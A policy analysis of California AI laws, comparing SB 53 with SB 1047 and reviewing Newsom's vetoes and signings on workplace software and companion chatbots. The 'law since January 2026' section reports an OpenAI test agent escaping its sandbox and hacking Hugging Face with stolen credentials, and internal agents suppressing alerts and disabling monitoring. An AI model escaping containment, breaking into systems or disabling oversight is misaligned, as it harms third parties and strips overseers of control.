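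The revenue threshold leaves out even more. Suppose a startup with $200 million in revenue spends $120 million to train a model just above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as Google. Under SB 53 it needs no safety framework, and it faces no fine if it neglects the few duties it has. The working group had warned against relying on ordinary measures of a company's size. SB 53 solves one of the problems the group raised by combining revenue with compute, so a bank with billions in revenue is not covered unless it trains a frontier model. It does not solve the other problem, which is that a small company can have a dangerous model.

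SB 53 does cover some models that SB 1047 would have missed. Heim and Koessler estimate that training a model just above the compute threshold cost about $70 million in 2024, which was too little for SB 1047 to apply. SB 53 covers such a model and will still cover it as computing prices fall. This is an improvement, but it concerns cheaper large models, not the small ones Newsom described.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. It said it had left these models out for now to avoid burdening smaller companies. The warning about future risk partly addresses Newsom's fear of a false sense of security, though he could have attached the same warning to SB 1047.

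SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider new evidence, international standards and how easily outsiders can verify who is covered. The review does not fully resolve the worry about writing a fixed number into law, because the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. SB 1047 would have let an agency change its compute threshold by regulation, so SB 53's threshold is harder to change than the one Newsom rejected. The review is also meant to keep the definitions focused on the frontier, so it is unlikely to extend them to small models.

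### What became of the deployment objection

SB 53's requirements do not depend on whether people use a model in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large developer must publish the same framework and reports for a model that people use for recipes as for one that helps run a hospital. The provision most closely related to use requires the developer to list a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

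The working group did not fill this gap either. Bommasani and colleagues took Newsom's request to be about frontier models and treated comments favoring rules for particular uses as out of scope. Newsom could have asked the group how to build a law around deployment, or raised the matter when he signed the bill. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that Californians could be more confident that frontier models are "responsibly developed and deployed", but he did not mention the settings in which people use them, model size or SB 1047.

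Deployment arguably matters less when the duties are light. Newsom had complained in 2024 about "stringent standards" for basic functions, and publishing a framework is much less demanding than a yearly audit. That position is sensible, but it changes the objection from one about deployment to one about how demanding the rules are.

### Did the report meet his demand for evidence?

Newsom has a better record on the evidence objection. He asked for expert analysis, waited nine months for it, and signed a bill that drew on it. In his signing message, he called the report a "roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". The legislature also cited the report in SB 53's findings.

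Li, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). This careful wording fits the law, which follows their advice on published safety practices, on incident reports from both developers and the public, and on starting with a narrow definition of an incident, but does much less about verification. A company has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for that use and doesn't protect independent researchers from a company's terms of service.

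The report offers little evidence for the law's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million, and recommends neither. Hooker's complaint that no government had justified its choice of compute threshold was still fair.

### Two readings of the signature

SB 53 can be read as the kind of law Newsom had asked for. It imposes lighter duties than SB 1047, it followed an expert study, and the state will review its definitions each year. He had accepted in his veto message that a California law on catastrophic risk might be warranted, so signing SB 53 did not reverse his position. His office was also more involved this time. Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", whereas in 2024 he had complained that the governor had not taken part.

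On the other reading, Newsom mainly objected to what SB 1047 would have cost companies. The best argument for this comes from comparing the two bills. Both define frontier models by the same amount of computation and neither considers deployment, so those features can't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The differences were that the state now had an expert report and that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases, and right for the attorney general to sue for damages.

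The effect of the report is harder to separate from the effect of the lighter duties because they arrived together. Outside assessment is the most useful case because the experts thought it was essential, but it was among the more expensive requirements for companies. If the report had been decisive, some requirement of this kind would probably have survived, especially since the summer version would have delayed audits until 2030. Its removal favors the view that the lighter duties mattered more. But legislators removed it, and that alone does not show that Newsom asked them to. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill and that it had lost safety and liability provisions.

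The companies' reactions also fit the second reading. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the signing. OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, welcomed the new law after Newsom signed it. OpenAI particularly liked the provision for aligning with federal rules, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard. These companies evidently found the compute threshold acceptable. According to the bill's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to keep publishing the frameworks and to follow what they published.

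The second reading is more convincing on size and deployment, while the first is somewhat convincing on evidence. Neither makes Newsom's decisions unreasonable. A governor can think that the evidence of catastrophic risk justifies a law that is cheap to comply with but not an expensive one, and new test results can make him more willing to act. But a governor with that view would have written a different veto message, one that estimated what audits and liability would cost and asked for a bill without them.

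### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

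The text of the law shows why. The theft and loss-of-control categories require a death or injury, and the catastrophic-harm category requires more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Only the category for deceptive models could have applied, and only if the agent had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The working group had recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident and widening it later. But SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services widen the definition, and the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover it, so only the legislature can change it.

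Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. SB 1047 would probably have done better here, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the developer would have had to report the attack only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm and involved a covered model. And since OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, a mandatory report might mainly have added speed or detail. The stronger point in Wiener's favor is that SB 1047 would have required safeguards and outside audits before the attack, though it is impossible to know whether they would have prevented it.

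The attack also counts against the deployment objection. The agent was in a test, with no customers using it, so a rule for hospitals, hiring or other sensitive settings would not have applied.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal concept for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and one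 of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

A public nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53. The deception claim overlaps with SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, and SB 53 offers him only fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have let him seek an injunction. The working group had foreseen something like this. In its history of the internet, it describes the first major computer worm, which infected 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day in 1988, and concludes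 that where specific rules are missing, oversight falls to the courts and general law.

The suit also mentions OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This is closer to SB 53's category for deceptive models. If OpenAI reported it to the state, the public has no right to see the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries with the incidents anonymized and grouped together.

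## Bills on chatbots, children and automated decisions, 2025

After signing SB 53, Newsom still had to decide on several bills that regulated AI by its use, which he had faulted SB 1047 for failing to do. They included SB 7, on software that disciplines or fires workers, and AB 1064, on chatbots that act as companions to children. He vetoed both two weeks later, on 13 October 2025, the last day for his decisions. The same day he announced 16 new laws on technology and online safety, including SB 243, a lighter law on companion chatbots.

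Whether the two vetoes are consistent with Newsom's SB 1047 letter depends on his reasons for them. They contradict the letter if he objected to the bills' aims, but not if he objected only to the drafting and would sign a better version.

### SB 7 and firing by software

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote SB 7, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored as the "No Robo Bosses Act". The enrolled text in GovBuddy's *SB 7* (2026) covers almost any software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and helps an employer make decisions that materially affect workers, including decisions about schedules, tasks, pay, discipline and firing. The bill applied to every public and private employer in California, regardless of the size of the employer or the AI model, and protected independent contractors as well as employees.

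The bill's central rule would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire a worker, or to "deactivate" (cut off) someone who finds work through an app. An employer that relied primarily on software would have needed a person to review the result and gather any other relevant evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The worker would have received written notice that software had played a part, and could have asked for a copy of the past year's data used in the decision.

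Other duties went well beyond firing:

- Employers had to tell affected workers in writing at least 30 days before introducing such software, and keep a current list of all of it.
- They had to tell job applicants if software would help decide who got the job.
- They could not use software to infer a worker's race, religion or other protected status, or to punish workers for using their legal rights.
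- They could not use customer ratings as the only or main data for any decision about a worker.

Assembly amendments had already removed the duties on companies that sell the software, the worker's right to appeal or correct errors, and the right to sue, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026). The final bill still required employers to describe a worker's right to correct data in their notices, although it no longer gave workers that right.

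Newsom gave three reasons for the veto, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted in full. The first was that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He had made a very similar complaint about SB 1047, that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", but the complaint is more accurate for this bill. The bill exempted only things like spam filters and calculators, so a café that used a simple program to assign shifts would probably have had to send its staff a formal notice.

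His second reason was that customer ratings could be a valuable way to reward good workers. The bill would have barred employers from using software to award bonuses based mainly on ratings, though ratings could still have played a smaller part. Newsom instead wanted a law against specific unfair uses.

The legislature could have answered both of these drafting complaints by narrowing two provisions, without changing the rule on firing. Newsom said he shared McNerney's concern about automated firing and did not criticize the wording of that rule. His only argument against it was his third reason, that forthcoming rules from the state privacy agency "partially covered" the problem and that the state should first see how well those rules worked.

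The bill's supporters argued that it left employers free to use software and only required a person to stay involved in the decisions that matter most to workers. McNerney called it "groundbreaking", according to BenefitsPRO (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce had asked for the veto in *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment*, objecting that the bill covered low-risk software and that "any misstep would result in costly penalties". The second objection seems overstated because the civil penalty was $500, although a court could have added punitive damages and legal fees. The Senate's analysis also lists employers' objections to the right to correct data and the right to sue, both of which the Assembly had removed from the bill.

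Newsom did not mention the bill's cost. The Labor Commissioner expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year, and more if workers filed over a few dozen complaints. State agencies would also have had to follow the bill as employers. The Assembly's fiscal staff did not know how many agencies used such software, but calculated that the state would pay $3 million a year if ten agencies each hired two people to handle the work.

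SB 7 passed the Senate by 28 to 9 and the Assembly by 45 to 17. The Assembly vote was nine short of the number needed to override a veto. The Senate let the veto stand on 2 March 2026. Newsom signed a second version, SB 947, later that year, according to Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026).

### Newsom's letter to the privacy agency

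Newsom's third reason depends on what the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules do, and he had tried to influence those rules. Voters created the agency in 2020 by passing Proposition 24, which also strengthened the state's privacy law and required the agency to write rules on automated decisions. A five-member board runs the agency, and the governor appoints two of the members, including the chair.

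The agency's early drafts covered software that substantially helped a person make a decision, as well as some targeted advertising and the use of personal data to train AI. In a letter of 23 April 2025, Newsom warned the agency that its draft would impose large costs and threaten California's lead in technology. He asked it to stay within the mandate voters had given it.

The board took up a much narrower draft on 1 May and adopted final rules on 24 July. Newsom supported the narrower version, but his letter was not the only reason for it. The board had already told its staff to narrow the draft at a meeting in early April.

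The final rules apply only when software fully or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. They do not apply if a manager understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the power to change the result. A business covered by the rules must tell people before it uses the software, explain on request how it reached a decision, and generally let them either opt out or appeal to a person. Some hiring and work-assignment decisions are also exempt from the opt-out.

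The Civil Rights Council, whose members the governor appoints, issued a second set of rules. Since 1 October 2025, its regulations have made explicit that California's law against workplace discrimination applies to decisions made with software. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested the software for bias, but the council did not require testing.

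| | SB 7 (vetoed) | Privacy agency's rules | Civil Rights Council's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | All, including governments | For-profit businesses above the privacy law's size limits | Those with at least five employees |
| Software | Helps with or replaces human judgment | Replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Makes or helps to make a decision |
| Firing by software alone | Forbidden | Allowed, usually with an opt-out or a human appeal | Allowed unless it discriminates |
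| What a fired worker can obtain | A copy of the data used | An explanation of how the software was used | No new right to information |

The description "partially covered" was accurate, because the agency's rules leave out people who work for governments, charities and many small firms. The rules also let a business fire someone by software alone if it offers an appeal, which may come after the worker has lost several weeks' pay. *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), the law firm Mintz's account of the veto, notes that Newsom did not elaborate on how much the rules would cover.

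SB 7 would also have duplicated notice requirements. It excused employers from similar notices required by other state laws but expressly kept the privacy agency's rules in force, so a large company could have had to comply with both. The legislature could have avoided this by letting one notice satisfy both.

Newsom argued that the state should first assess the rules, but nobody could have measured how well they worked while he was in office. Businesses do not have to follow the agency's requirements on automated decisions until 1 January 2027, a few days before his term as governor ends. He signed SB 947 without waiting for that assessment.

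### AB 1064 and the risk of a ban

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, and the child-safety group Common Sense Media sponsored it. The bill addressed companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship with the user. The California State Assembly's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes two of the lawsuits behind the bill, in which the families of Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, accused chatbot companies of contributing to the boys' suicides.

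The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that remembered the user in order to personalize later conversations, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. It excluded bots used only for customer service, research or technical help. General chatbots such as ChatGPT could count if they behaved like companions.

A company could not have offered a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was "foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

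- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering mental health therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- sexually explicit conversation;
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety;
- putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards.

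Until 2027, the ban would have applied only if the company actually knew that a user was a child. From 2027, the company would have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child. Children, their parents and the attorney general could have sued.

AB 1064 was a use-based rule that depended on who was using the chatbot and how the chatbot behaved, regardless of the model's size. Newsom called the behavior it targeted "abhorrent" and said he strongly supported the bill's goal. He vetoed it because its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He wrote that teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely, and promised to work with the legislature on a bill the following year.

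His worry had some basis. Because a language model's answers vary, no developer can guarantee that it will never flatter a user or give bad advice about food. A company can easily foresee that its chatbot will sometimes do so, which makes "foreseeably capable" a very demanding standard. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. A kind answer might count as putting the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy. In its veto request, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), the coalition also complained of vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards".

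But Newsom did not discuss how companies could have kept offering chatbots to minors under the bill. It covered only chatbots that met all three parts of its definition, so a company could have offered minors a version that kept no memory of them, or one without unprompted questions about their feelings. A homework tutor needs neither feature. Companies might still have blocked minors to avoid lawsuits, since a model can produce an emotional question that its developer never planned. A "total ban" was therefore possible but not inevitable.

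After the veto, Bauer-Kahan similarly told Axios in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill targeted chatbots' most harmful characteristics and would still have allowed educational tools. She was open to talks with the governor's office, but Axios found it unclear what changes would satisfy him, and his office did not respond to its questions. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), James Steyer, who runs the group, blamed the industry's lobbying for the veto.

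Newsom objected to how the bill was drafted, and a fairly small change could have met much of his objection. The bill could have required companies to take reasonable measures against each kind of harm instead of prohibiting chatbots capable of it. The Assembly had passed the final version by 60 to 8 and the Senate by 31 to 6, more than two-thirds of each house, but legislators did not override the veto. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), Newsom kept his promise on 10 September 2026 by signing SB 1119, which requires safety audits of chatbots that children use.

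### What SB 243 requires instead

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, is the less restrictive bill. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

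An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law took effect in January 2026, and from July 2027 operators must report to the Department of Public Health on their protocols and on how often they referred users to crisis services.

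The two bills differ most over conversations that are harmful but neither sexual nor about suicide. SB 243 does little about a chatbot that encourages a 15-year-old to stop eating or to distrust her parents. AB 1064 would have barred the company from offering her that chatbot if such behavior was foreseeable. But SB 243's suicide protocol also protects adults, whom AB 1064 did not cover.

Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, reported that Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it, and that Newsom's office took part in the discussions over the bill. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, concluded from the two decisions that Newsom had largely sided with the technology groups.

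SB 243 regulates a specific use of AI, companion chatbots, and includes a right to sue, which the AI industry rarely welcomes. Its reporting requirement also fits Newsom's preference for evidence. He wrote that the reports would help policymakers understand how these chatbots affect mental health.

### Health professionals, police reports, deepfakes and legal defenses

AB 489, one of four other, narrower laws from 2025, forbids AI systems and their advertising from using terms that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Some chatbots had claimed to be licensed therapists and invented license numbers. The law still allows chatbots to give medical advice and sets no standard for its quality.

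SB 524 requires police officers to disclose when AI has written any part of a report and to sign a statement that the contents are accurate. Agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the software. A defense lawyer can then compare the draft with the report the officer signed. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), a review for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes the draft requirement as a practical response to Axon's report-writing product Draft One, which by design did not save first drafts. The law also stops vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give them.

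AB 621 extends the law on sexual deepfakes beyond the people who make them to businesses that knowingly help. Victims can seek up to $250,000 from a third party that knowingly aids distribution, according to *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Public prosecutors can also sue. Apps that advertise the ability to "undress" people in photographs are an obvious target.

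AB 316 is the broadest of the four. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system cannot argue in defense that it acted autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue. If a hospital's software misses a tumor, for example, the hospital cannot defend itself by saying that the software made its own decision, but it can still argue that the error did not cause the patient's injury or that nobody could have foreseen it.

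AB 316 applies to any AI system, from a recipe app to a frontier model, in any setting. Like AB 2013, it is therefore hard to reconcile with Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored whether AI was deployed in a high-risk setting. It is still a sensible law because it adds no paperwork and matters only after someone has been harmed.

SB 524 and AB 489 are better evidence for Newsom's stated position, because police reports affect whether prosecutors charge people and health advice can affect whether patients seek treatment. But both laws mostly require honesty about whether AI produced the report or advice. Neither limits what AI may decide, whereas SB 1120 did so for health insurance in 2024.

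### AB 1018 in 2025 and 2026

Again, the bill that best matched Newsom's 2024 letter never reached him. AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's successor to AB 2930, covered decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care, finance and more. The 2025 version would have required developers to evaluate their systems' performance and given the people affected an explanation, a chance to correct mistakes and a right to appeal. Its sponsors were the California branch of the Service Employees International Union and TechEquity Action, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018 Third Reading* (2025).

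AB 1018 passed the Assembly by 50 to 16 in June 2025 and cleared two Senate committees. On 12 September, hours before the legislature adjourned for the year, Bauer-Kahan announced that she was holding it over. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) describes the pause as time for more negotiation and "productive conversations with the Governor's office". The bill had more than 70 opponents, according to LAist. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the technology industry.

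Senators took the bill up again on 21 August 2026 and cut it heavily. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a statement from the Orange County Business Council, lists the main changes:

- Developers no longer had to carry out impact assessments or submit to outside audits. Their main duty was to give customers instructions and technical information.
- Most of an affected person's rights applied only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refused loan or a markedly worse price.
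- Businesses had 30 days instead of five to send certain notices.
- Several decisions about education dropped out, and some health care companies gained exemptions.

The council called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it created a separate California system of compliance and liability. That objection would apply to almost any state law on the subject, so more amendments would probably not have changed the council's position.

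The Senate amended the bill again on 28 August. California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the only day left for a vote was 31 August, the last day of the session. The action history in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* ends on 30 August, when the Senate placed the bill in line for a final vote. There is no record of that vote. The two-year session is over and the bill cannot continue, although CalMatters' *AB 1018* still lists it as "In Progress". The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that the bill missed the deadline and is dead.

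Newsom neither signed nor vetoed AB 1018. The talks with his office in 2025 show he had some influence over the bill, but they do not show what he asked for. He may have wanted a version he could sign, or been glad to see it stall. General bills on automated decisions failed in both 2024 and 2026 without his public endorsement.

### The tally for 2025

Newsom received 917 bills in 2025 and vetoed 123 of them, or 13.4%, according to Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025). The average veto rate over the past decade was 15%.

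The reviews by Mithani and by Williams and Tobin-Miyaji cover 11 bills that were mainly about AI systems, including three not yet discussed here. AB 853 delayed and expanded the 2024 law on labeling AI content. AB 979 requires a plan for sharing information about cyberattacks on AI systems. Newsom vetoed SB 11, which would have applied existing laws on impersonation to AI copies of people's faces and voices.

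| Bill | Subject | Deployment criterion met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7 | Software that manages or fires workers | Critical decisions | Vetoed |
| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children | High-risk environment, arguably | Vetoed |
| SB 11 | Digital copies of people | None | Vetoed |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | High-risk environment, arguably | Signed |
| AB 489 | AI posing as health professionals | High-risk environment | Signed |
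| SB 524 | AI in police reports | High-risk environment, sensitive data | Signed |
| AB 621 | Sexual deepfakes | None | Signed |
| AB 316 | Blaming AI in lawsuits | None | Signed |
| AB 853 | Labeling AI content | None | Signed |
| AB 979 | Cyberattacks on AI systems | None | Signed |
| SB 53 | Frontier models | None | Signed |

SB 11 had passed both houses without a no vote. In his veto, Newsom objected to one provision, which required AI tools that can copy a person to show users a link to a legal warning, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for leaving it out. He wrote that it was "unclear whether a warning would be sufficient" to deter wrongdoers. His doubt was reasonable, but the veto also blocked the bill's clearer rules against impersonation.

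Newsom vetoed three of the 11 bills, or 27%, about twice his overall rate of 13.4%. With so few bills, the difference could easily be due to chance. If each bill had an independent 13.4% chance of a veto, three or more vetoes would happen about 17% of the time. A wider definition of an AI bill could include AB 325, a law he signed on price-fixing by algorithm, and SB 771, a bill he vetoed on social media algorithms that promote hateful content. He would then have vetoed four of 13, or 31%.

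Across both years, Newsom vetoed six of the 14 AI bills that met one of his own deployment criteria and only two of the other 22, the opposite of what his SB 1047 letter would lead one to expect. If the eight vetoes had fallen at random, six or more would have landed in the first group about 3% of the time. Leaving the two chatbot bills out of that group raises the figure to about 6%. These numbers depend on judgments about how to classify the bills, and two of the vetoes concerned autonomous vehicles that other state rules already controlled.

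### Did he support rules on the most important decisions?

Newsom's defenders can make a good case for both vetoes based on the bills' details. SB 7 would have required notices about trivial software and overlapped with new rules that had not yet taken effect. AB 1064 would have set a standard that a general chatbot might never meet. Newsom also had an alternative to each bill (the privacy agency's rules for SB 7, and SB 243 for AB 1064), which he did not have when he vetoed SB 1047.

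More fundamentally, such bills are difficult because a rule on automated decisions affects nearly every employer, landlord and bank, not just the handful of companies affected by a rule on frontier models. SB 7's registered opponents included hospitals, grocers, winegrape growers, counties and dozens of local chambers of commerce. Use-based rules can easily cost more in total than the model-based rule Newsom rejected, as Dean Ball had warned after the 2024 veto. Nothing in Newsom's letter suggests that he had considered this.

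Newsom's critics can reply that he was partly responsible for the gap in regulation. He asked the privacy agency to narrow its rules in April, then cited those rules in October as a reason not to pass a law. The agency would probably have narrowed them anyway, but a governor who thought critical decisions were the right target for regulation had little reason to ask for narrower rules. He could have asked for lower costs while defending strong protections for people affected by firing, lending and housing decisions.

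The critics can also point to how Newsom responded to the trade group NetChoice. On the day he signed SB 53, it asked him to veto five other bills, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills*. He vetoed SB 7, AB 1064 and SB 771, but signed AB 56 on social media warning labels and AB 1043 on checking users' ages. Google and Meta had backed AB 1043, so only AB 56 clearly went against the large platforms. This record suggests that the industry influenced Newsom's decisions but did not control them.

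On the evidence of 2025 alone, the critics have the better argument about automated decisions and a weaker one about chatbots. Newsom signed a chatbot law that year and said what kind of further bill he wanted. He signed no bill on automated decisions about people's jobs, and his only stated reason for rejecting the ban on firing by software alone was that other rules might address part of the problem. His signature on SB 947 a year later makes it more likely that he objected to SB 7's breadth rather than its purpose. SB 947 covers only work, so it does not help people whom software turns down for a loan or an apartment.

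## Worker, health care and child-safety bills, 2026

By the end of his last regular signing season, on 30 September 2026, Newsom had signed successors to both use-based bills he vetoed in October 2025. He signed SB 1119, on children and companion chatbots, on 10 September, and SB 947, on firing by software, on the last day. Legislators had passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August alone, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

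If the two successor bills fixed the faults Newsom had complained about in 2025, his signatures suggest that he meant what he wrote in his vetoes. Otherwise, something else had changed to make him sign them.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

Senator McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026. *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described it as an updated SB 7 that addresses the concerns in the governor's veto letter. The table compares the text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) with that in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

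| Provision | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Discipline or firing by software alone | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cutting off app-based workers by software alone | Forbidden | Not mentioned in the ban |
| Human check when the employer relies mainly on software | Review the result and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision, or do not use the result |
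| Notice before using the software | To workers and job applicants | None |
| List of all such software in use | Required | Not required |
| Notice after discipline or firing | Required if software was the main basis | The same, and it must state that a person corroborated the result |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the past year's data | Description of the data |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main data | No limit |
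| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows that it used software |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |

Newsom objected that SB 7 required notices about "even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 defines an automated decision system in the same words, so it still covers a café's program for assigning shifts. Unlike SB 7, however, it doesn't require the café to announce or list the program. The café only has to avoid a few forbidden uses, such as inferring workers' race or religion. Further requirements apply if it disciplines or fires workers based on the program's output. Newsom also objected to SB 7's limit on customer ratings, which SB 947 omits.

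SB 947 does much less to address Newsom's third reason for vetoing SB 7, that the state should first see how well the privacy agency's new rules worked. It leaves those rules in force alongside its own, as SB 7 would have. Businesses did not yet have to follow the agency's rules in September 2026, so Newsom had no more evidence of how they worked than he had a year earlier. SB 947 does overlap with the rules less than SB 7 did, because it requires fewer notices. But the need for this evidence was his only stated objection to the ban on firing by software alone, and he signed that ban without it.

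### What SB 947 does for a worker

SB 947 requires a less extensive human review than SB 7 did, but gives the reviewer's conclusion more force. Suppose a warehouse's software scores a worker as too slow based on how often she scans packages. Under SB 7, her manager would have had to gather any other relevant information, such as her personnel file. Under SB 947, he can just check the scanning records that produced the score. But if those records don't support the score, or if he finds it misleading because her scanner was broken for a week, the employer may not use it to fire her. SB 7 had no rule for what should happen if the reviewer disagreed with the software.

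These protections apply only if the employer relied "primarily" on software. An employer that treats the score as a minor factor owes the worker no notice, so she may never learn that software was involved. The new burden of proof helps, because an employer accused of breaking the rule must show that it did not rely mainly on software or that it followed the law. But someone must first show that the employer used software.

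The legislature also narrowed the bill before passing it. Earlier versions let workers sue, covered independent contractors and required employers to hand over a copy of the data, according to successive summaries collected by CalMatters. Under the final law, only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring a case. The removal of contractors probably matters most, because software often manages ride-hailing and delivery drivers, whom California law generally treats as contractors. The burden-of-proof clause still mentions "deactivation", apparently left over from a draft that protected them.

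The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, objecting to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", as WilmerHale reported. The objection has some merit, because the definition of the software is as broad as before and the law doesn't define how much reliance counts as "primarily". But the duties are now much lighter, and employers have until 1 July 2027 to prepare.

### From AB 1064 to SB 1119

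Newsom had promised to work with legislators on a new chatbot bill that built on SB 243. SB 1119 did so. Senator Padilla and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who were behind the two 2025 bills, wrote it with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. They called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI over his death.

| Provision | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No companion chatbots for minors if listed harms are foreseeable | Reasonable measures to prevent listed behavior |
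| Behavior listed | Six kinds | Fourteen kinds |
| Flattery | Validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety | Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context |
| Risk assessment | None | Before release of a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Default limits | None | One hour at a time and two hours a day, with no push notifications |
| Parental controls | None | Required, including a way to block children under 16 |
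| Outside audits | None | Every two years, at first only for large companies |
| Lawsuits by families | Allowed | Allowed if the child suffers actual harm |

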